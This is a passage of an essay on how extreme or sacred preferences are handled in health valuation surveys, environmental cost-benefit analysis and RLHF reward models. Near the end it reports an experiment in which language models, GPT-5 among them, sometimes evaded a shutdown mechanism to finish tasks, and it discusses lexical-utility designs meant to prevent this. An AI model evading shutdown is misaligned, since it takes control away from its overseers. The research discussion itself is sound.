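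Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, set out the plan for a replacement. They list complaints about the earlier study, including clusters of answers at round numbers such as −1, −0.5 and 0, which suggest that some respondents stopped at convenient values. A Tobit model treats an answer of −1 the same way whether the respondent chose it for convenience or wanted to go lower. For the new study, the researchers trained interviewers more thoroughly and checked their work every week. They also showed respondents the ranking implied by their ten answers, let them mark any answer they would reconsider, and excluded the marked answers.

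*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 1,200 interviews, analysed with a Tobit model that allows for some people rating everything lower than others do. ISPOR's plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, puts the worst possible state at −0.567, compared with −0.594 in the old set. That similarity doesn't show that a curve and a floor are interchangeable, because the two studies were thirty years apart and used different questions, and "worst" means something different on a five-level questionnaire.

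Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE adopted the new value set on 27 August 2026. He wrote for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, which had rerun 71 past decisions with the new set. In the rerun, treatments that prolong life generally became more cost-effective, and treatments that only improve quality of life became less so. One would expect this if the new set rates many states of illness higher. When a state's value rises from 0.4 to 0.5, each extra year lived in it adds 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.4, but curing the illness for a year adds 0.5 instead of 0.6.

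NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out because treatments for them may look less cost-effective, but it considered the change justified by better evidence. The patients' health is the same under both value sets, so the choice of how to average other people's answers may decide whether these patients get a drug.

### People who will not name a price

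Environmental economists often use contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay to protect something or accept in return for losing it. In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, a discussion paper that led to a 1995 article, Spash and Hanley found that a significant proportion of people refused to trade biodiversity for other goods. They concluded that money bids fail to measure what these people gain or lose. In *Investigating Individual Motives for Environmental Action* (1998), Spash studied such refusals together with people's beliefs and attitudes.

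The method fails for someone like Clara in different ways depending on the question. If a survey asks what she would accept to let the forest go, no sum is enough. If it asks what she would pay to save it, she would give everything she owns. She would also give everything to save a hundredth of it, so her answer depends on her wealth and not on how much of the forest is saved. Edwards, in *Ethical Preferences and the Assessment of Existence Values*, makes a similar point about people who act from an ethical commitment to others. The amounts they would pay or accept can still be defined, but they no longer measure changes in those people's own welfare.

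Hanley, Spash and Walker (1995), in *Problems in valuing the benefits of biodiversity protection*, explain why this threatens cost-benefit analysis as a whole. The analysis relies on the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a project if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if no compensation is paid. If no amount would compensate one of the losers, the project fails the test. Hanley and colleagues conclude that the more people have lexical preferences, the weaker the case for using cost-benefit analysis to decide on such projects.

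They also found that many people know little about what biodiversity means, which makes the refusals harder to interpret. A person may refuse a price because she puts nature above any amount of money, or because she doesn't understand what she is being asked to sell. In experiments on sacred values, many people who ruled out every trade later accepted one that carried only a tiny risk, which is another reason to doubt the refusals.

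### Leaving the refusers out

When someone refuses to pay, analysts commonly ask why. If he says the marsh is worth nothing to him, or that he can't afford to pay, the analyst keeps his answer of $0. If he says that nature shouldn't have a price, or that the polluter should pay, the analyst classes his reply as a protest answer and often drops it.

Suppose 100 people live near a marsh, and draining it would bring them benefits worth $3,000 in total. Eighty would pay $20 each to keep it, and the other twenty refuse to name a price.

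| Treatment of the twenty refusals | Value of the marsh | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as $0 | $1,600 | Drain |
| Drop them and apply the others' average to all 100 people | $2,000 | Drain |
| Count each as $200 | $5,600 | Keep |
| Count each as total wealth of $50,000 | $1,001,600 | Keep |

Dropping the twenty people gives their views zero weight, so the marsh would still be valued at $2,000 if all of them had wanted it drained.

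There is a reasonable defence for leaving these refusals out. A $0 from someone who would never sell the marsh misstates how much they value it and drags the average down. Many protesters object to the tax or distrust the people who would spend it, so their refusals don't show what the marsh is worth to them. Any number the analyst filled in would be invented, and it would decide the outcome, because the marsh would survive only if he counted each refusal as more than $70. If he set no limit on the value of a refusal, one person could veto what everyone else wants.

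But people who refuse for moral reasons probably care more about the marsh than most, so dropping them biases the result towards draining it. A person who turns down every sum on the questionnaire has also shown that the marsh is worth at least the largest sum to her. An analyst could treat her answer as a lower limit, just as health economists treat −1 as an upper limit. He would first have to separate her from those who merely dislike the tax. Edwards proposed something similar when he asked researchers to collect people's motives. For someone who means her refusal literally, any finite estimate would still be too low.

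The strongest argument for dropping people who refuse is that their refusals could otherwise act as an unlimited veto. A cap already prevents that, so the argument doesn't justify dropping people whose refusal is clearly about the marsh.

### From a survey to a shared objective

An AI that combines people's utilities could copy several of these practices. It could read an answer at the end of its scale as "this or more", and check how each repair affects moderate members before adopting it. Like the British interviewers, it could show people what their answers imply and let them reconsider. It should then ask again instead of discarding an extreme answer, because in a small group the person may be the only one who holds that view.

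The health data themselves are less useful to an AI. A time trade-off involves no gambles, so its values can serve as utilities only if people are risk-neutral about how long they live in good health. The method also depends on two outcomes that nearly everyone finds important, and there is no equally natural pair for money or forests.

Of the 29 studies that allowed values below death, 27 asked respondents only about hypothetical health states. One of the other two asked patients about their own condition two months earlier, generally chronic malnutrition. Their average rating was −0.30, so people who have lived through an illness can also rate it below death. Overruling a member of the public about an imagined illness changes a statistic, whereas an AI that overrules a member of its group changes what happens to that person.

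An extreme answer also shifts the average more in a smaller group. One answer of −39 lowers the average by 0.03 if the other 1,199 answers are 0.2, but by almost 8 in a household of five where the other four answers are 0.2. A health service could therefore include an occasional extreme answer without adjusting it, but a household's AI could not.

Dropping people is even harder to justify for an AI than for a survey. A cost-benefit analysis is usually one input into a decision, and people who refused to name a price can still vote, speak at a public hearing or go to court. If the AI makes all of a group's decisions, its shared objective may be the only place where Clara's views count. Without her utility, the AI would fell the whole forest to give Ben one more unit.

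## AI systems trained on preferences: what becomes of extreme preferences

Developers of AI chatbots show a person two answers to the same request and record which one she prefers, rather than asking for her utility function. They use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula that turns choices into scores determines how much influence people like Ana and Clara get, even if nobody involved has decided how much they should get.

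### From choices to rewards

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The gap in reward then equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Picking A 60 times in 100 implies a gap of 0.41, 99 times in 100 a gap of 4.6, and 999 times in 1,000 a gap of 6.9. Always picking A implies an infinite gap, because any finite gap would leave some chance of choosing B.

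The gap measures how consistently a person chooses, which may differ from how much she cares. Clara would always choose a standing forest over a felled one, but she would also always choose $11 over $10, so the model gives both choices an infinite gap. A record of choices also can't establish that someone would always pick one option over another. A person who picks an option 99% of the time has a 37% chance of picking it every time in 100 comparisons.

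In practice, the fitted gap is finite, and its size depends on the developer's settings. Suppose a person picks A in all 100 comparisons. Developers often add a penalty for large rewards, called a regularizer, to the error that the fitting procedure minimizes. If the penalty is λ/2 times the square of the gap, the same 100 choices produce a fitted gap of 3.4 when λ is 1, 5.2 when λ is 0.1 and 7.2 when λ is 0.01. If the developer instead clips all gaps at 5, those choices produce a gap of 5.

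*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) is the classic account of how extreme preferences can make a training penalty ineffective. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier version, which keeps it from giving only the highest-scoring answers. But if every comparison favors answer A over answer B, the estimated gap between their scores can be infinite, and the best policy then never gives B, however strong the penalty is. This is common with small samples. If people prefer A 80% of the time, five comparisons will all favor A about a third of the time.

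Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF often escapes this result because reward models fit one-sided data imperfectly, so the rewards they assign stay finite. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the chatbot on the choices without a reward model, loses this accidental protection. They propose maximizing the probability that people prefer an answer instead of the log-odds, which bounds the objective because a probability can't exceed 1. With log-odds, raising that probability from 99% to 99.3% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. With their method, the increase from 50% to 60% counts about 30 times as much as the other. They proved their results and illustrated them on small artificial problems.

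Research since then has paid more attention to what happens when the people making the choices disagree.

### One reward model for everyone

RLHF normally fits a single reward model to everyone's choices. Suppose 10% of people always pick A over B, and the other 90% pick A 40% of the time. A then wins 46% of all comparisons, so the fitted reward for A minus that for B is −0.16. If everyone had picked A 40% of the time, the difference would have been −0.41. The 10% therefore narrow the gap, but B still has the higher reward.

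The table shows what happens as the 10% become more consistent. The last column is the average gap when a separate gap is fitted to each person.

| How often the 10% pick A | Their own gap | Gap fitted to pooled choices | Average of separate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 90% | 2.2 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 99% | 4.6 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Always | infinite | −0.16 | infinite |

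In the pooled fit, each person who always picks A offsets only five people who pick it 40% of the time, however strongly she feels. A person with a sacred value therefore counts as one consistent voter. This is truncation, but it is unintended, unlike the caps on Ana's utility. Averaging utility gaps fitted separately for each person can instead give extreme preferences too much weight. The 10% prevail once they pick A more than about 97.5% of the time, and if they always pick it, they outweigh any number of others unless a regularizer keeps their gaps finite.

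More data of the same kind would not show which result is right. A would also receive 46% of choices if everybody picked it 46% of the time. The average utility gap would then be −0.16, but in the example it can be arbitrarily large. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mathematical results, explains that this ambiguity arises with every nonlinear rule linking utility to choice probability.

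*The Sign Estimator*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), gives a similar example. Seventy percent of users slightly prefer an option, with a gap of 1, and 30% oppose it with a gap of M. The average gap is already negative at M = 3 and falls to −29.3 at M = 100. But because the option wins at least 51% of comparisons, the pooled fit favors it at every M.

Aouad and colleagues also analyse rewards that depend on several features of an answer. They show that under certain assumptions the pooled fit weights each user by how unpredictable their choices are, and conclude that it ignores the most confident users in the limit. This overstates the effect, because as a user's preferences become stronger, the shrinking weight multiplies a larger preference. With a single feature that follows a standard bell curve, preferences of strength 1, 10 and 100 have an influence of 0.21, 0.39 and 0.40. The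 influence levels off, as it does for the consistent voter in the table.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, fits rewards so that they agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. It provably recovers the ranking by average utility if users' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with artificial personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the true average ranking from 12% to 8%. But a small group with an extreme preference on one side breaks the symmetry, and in the example above the sign estimator would still favor B.

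Pooling treats Clara better than range normalization does in one respect. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that the pooled fit ranks answers by their Borda scores if each answer can have any reward. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It can be calculated without utilities, so Clara's lists cause no difficulty. She counts as one voter on the forest, and when two answers leave the same amount of forest standing, she also counts as one voter on the money. Range normalization gave her the influence of ten people on the forest and none on the other nine issues.

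Her vote can still be lost before the fitting begins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority judgment. In the example with 46% for A, the data would then record a win for B, just as they would if the 10% had not taken part.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the worst case. In their model, every user's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1. The log-odds of a choice equal the difference in utility multiplied by a number β, which is the same for all users. A method's distortion is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the least favorable case. They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

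(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Let β be 10, and suppose 4.8% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and all other answers 0. The remaining users give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. Every answer then wins half its comparisons, so the data don't show which one is special, and a method choosing among many answers can find it only by luck. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of the others.

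The theorem depends heavily on the limits on utility. Since two utilities can differ by at most 1, no user's log-odds of picking one option over another can exceed β. Including someone who picks A 99 times in 100 requires a β of at least 4.6, and at 4.6 the formula gives 2.3. For someone who picks A 999 times in 1,000, it gives 3.5. No finite β allows for a person who always picks A, so the theorem sets no limit on the loss once such people are included. Similarly, if Ana's utility could reach 1,000 instead of 1, with the same randomness in her choices, rescaling it to fit the model would multiply β, and roughly the distortion, by 1,000.

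RLHF's distortion can be considerably higher than the formula gives, even with β fixed. Gölz and colleagues show that when nothing ties the chatbot to its earlier version, the distortion is at least about β for large β, which is twice the best possible value, and at most the square of the formula's value. When the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier version, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unlimited for a given β if developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently.

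One of their proofs shows that pooling can also give a minority far too much weight. Suppose nearly everyone assigns answer C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0, while two people in 10,000 want only B. Almost all comparisons involve C, which nearly always beats A and B. With β at 10, the rare wins that the two people give B are enough to raise its fitted reward above A's. If the earlier version of the chatbot almost never produced C, the trained chatbot chooses mainly between A and B, and it gives B. B's average utility is 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for A.

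A method called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure and achieves the best possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Because it doesn't fit a reward, one-sided choices don't produce infinite numbers. But it also picks B in the example with 46% for A, and it can't find the special answer that 4.8% of users want. Gölz and colleagues give proofs but no simulations or trained models.

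### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answer, but chatbots often know something about their users and can answer them differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, build on this with a method that takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and needs only one comparison per user. They prove that, with enough data, it achieves the best possible distortion within every group at once, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group. If almost all members of a group share a favorite answer that the chatbot is free to give, that group loses hardly any welfare.

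Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. With one simulated choice per person in the training data, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A second test used ratings generated by a language model. The theory again assumes utilities between 0 and 1, and they point out that when choices become almost perfectly consistent, they no longer reveal how strongly anyone feels.

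People can each have a different coffee, but a decision to cut down a forest affects everyone. To make shared decisions like this, the AI has to combine people's separate rewards again, which requires a common scale.

Fitting a separate reward to each person also requires many choices from that person. If everyone makes a single choice and the regularizer has λ = 1, every fitted gap is either 0.40 or −0.40, whether the person cares a lot or a little. Adding the gaps then amounts to majority voting. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that need only a few choices per person because they build each user's reward from components shared by everyone. These components might poorly represent someone whose values resemble nobody else's. The survey also covers ways to learn more from each person. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in a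 population, and the time someone takes to choose gives some information about how strongly they feel.

Forced choices also hide incomparability, another kind of extreme preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), discusses people who find two answers incomparable but have to pick one. They may choose differently each time, which makes them look irrational. If a woman who regards both a forest and a burial ground as sacred picks each half the time, a Bradley–Terry model estimates no utility gap between the two sites, as it would for someone who cares about neither. Adding $10 to one option could distinguish the two people, because the indifferent person would then always choose that option and the woman might not.

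### When rewards depend on features

A deployed reward model calculates an answer's score from its features, because it can't store a separate score for every possible answer. This limits the rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward multiplies the feature by a fixed number, so it can rank the answers in that order or the reverse, but it can't put the middle one first. For the same reason, a linear reward based on forest area and money always sets some rate of exchange between them, which Clara rejects.

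Earlier work by Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the shared objective can go against a unanimous preference even when no gambles are involved. A linear reward fitted in the usual way can rank answer B above answer A although everyone prefers A, because ranking this pair wrongly may improve the fit on many other comparisons.

Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula and look for the smallest total deviation that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. New answers have no fitted deviations, so a second version also reduces the errors the linear part makes on its own. They tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.5% of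 the unanimous and majority preferences, while the new method's linear reward reversed 1.4%.

The result depends on real human rankings, but Nasipuri and colleagues did not train a language model. Their method also uses only the majority's preference between answers, so if one of the five people holds a sacred value, that value affects a comparison only when the other four are evenly split.

No study appears to have measured how a deployed chatbot weighs people with unbounded or sacred values. The research on pooling consists of proofs, simulations and small tests on ratings or rankings. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on choices that differ only in whether a tenth of the raters always protect the forest, and then comparing how often each copy recommends felling it. Varying the regularizer would show how much of the difference depends on the developer's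 settings.

### Lexical priorities by design

Some AI methods deliberately put one aim above all others. Lexicographic reinforcement learning gives the system an ordered list of rewards. The system first finds the policies that do best on the first reward, then chooses among those by the second. Since exact ties are rare, practical versions usually accept any policy within a small tolerance of the best. If the first reward is the expected share of forest left standing and the tolerance is 0.1%, the AI may give up a thousandth of the forest for money but no more. The developer has to choose the tolerance, just as he would have to choose Clara's M.

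Training under constraints instead maximizes one reward while keeping some expected harm within a limit. If the limit on the expected loss of forest were 1%, training would give the system no reason to reduce the loss from 1% to zero, whereas Clara would give up anything for that reduction. A common way to enforce the limit is to add a penalty for each unit of harm, raise it while the system exceeds the limit, and lower it when the system is safely below. The penalty is always finite, but if it keeps rising until the system is back within the limit, it will eventually outweigh any fixed benefit of exceeding it.

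Benavoli and colleagues argue for lexical utilities in the design of AI systems that people can switch off. They describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. In a standard expected-utility model, evading shutdown is the right choice whenever it has the higher expected utility. Designers could make the AI prefer being shut down, but it might then try to cause a shutdown.

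Their solution makes the value of shutting down depend on what the human asks for. If she says "shut down", obeying is infinitely better than evading the instruction, and if she doesn't, the AI gets on with its task. They represent this with lists of utilities in which the shutdown instruction comes first, an approach Hausner developed for preferences without continuity. The argument is theoretical, and they don't show that training a language model would produce such preferences.

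It is less clear whether safety requires an infinite weight. Suppose obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 and finishing any task is worth at most 10. An AI with these utilities would never openly disobey to finish a task, but it would accept a 0.5% risk of missing the instruction to finish a task worth 10, since the expected loss is only 5. Lexical utilities rule out this trade, but the AI would then abandon every task to make a missed instruction even slightly less likely, much as it withheld Ben's medicine to protect the forest. A large finite weight avoids that problem as long as the value of tasks has a known limit. If their value has no limit, some task will eventually be worth more than obedience.

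These designs protect the priorities of whoever builds or configures the system. Benavoli and colleagues suggest, for example, that the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from a developer or a business) could take strict priority over anything the user writes. If a timber company deployed a chatbot with instructions to recommend logging, Clara's wishes would come second however strongly she held them. A developer could also give strict priority to a value many users hold sacred, but the developer would decide which values qualify.

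Extending these methods to put each user's own sacred values first would not be simple. It would bring back the problems of putting the forest first for everyone, including Ruth's reason to lie, and the AI would also need a rule for conflicts between two people's sacred values. Constraints are easier to use for several people at once, because an AI could promise Clara that the expected loss of forest will stay below 1% and make similar promises to others. But the group would still have to agree on the limits and decide what the AI should do when it can't keep every promise.
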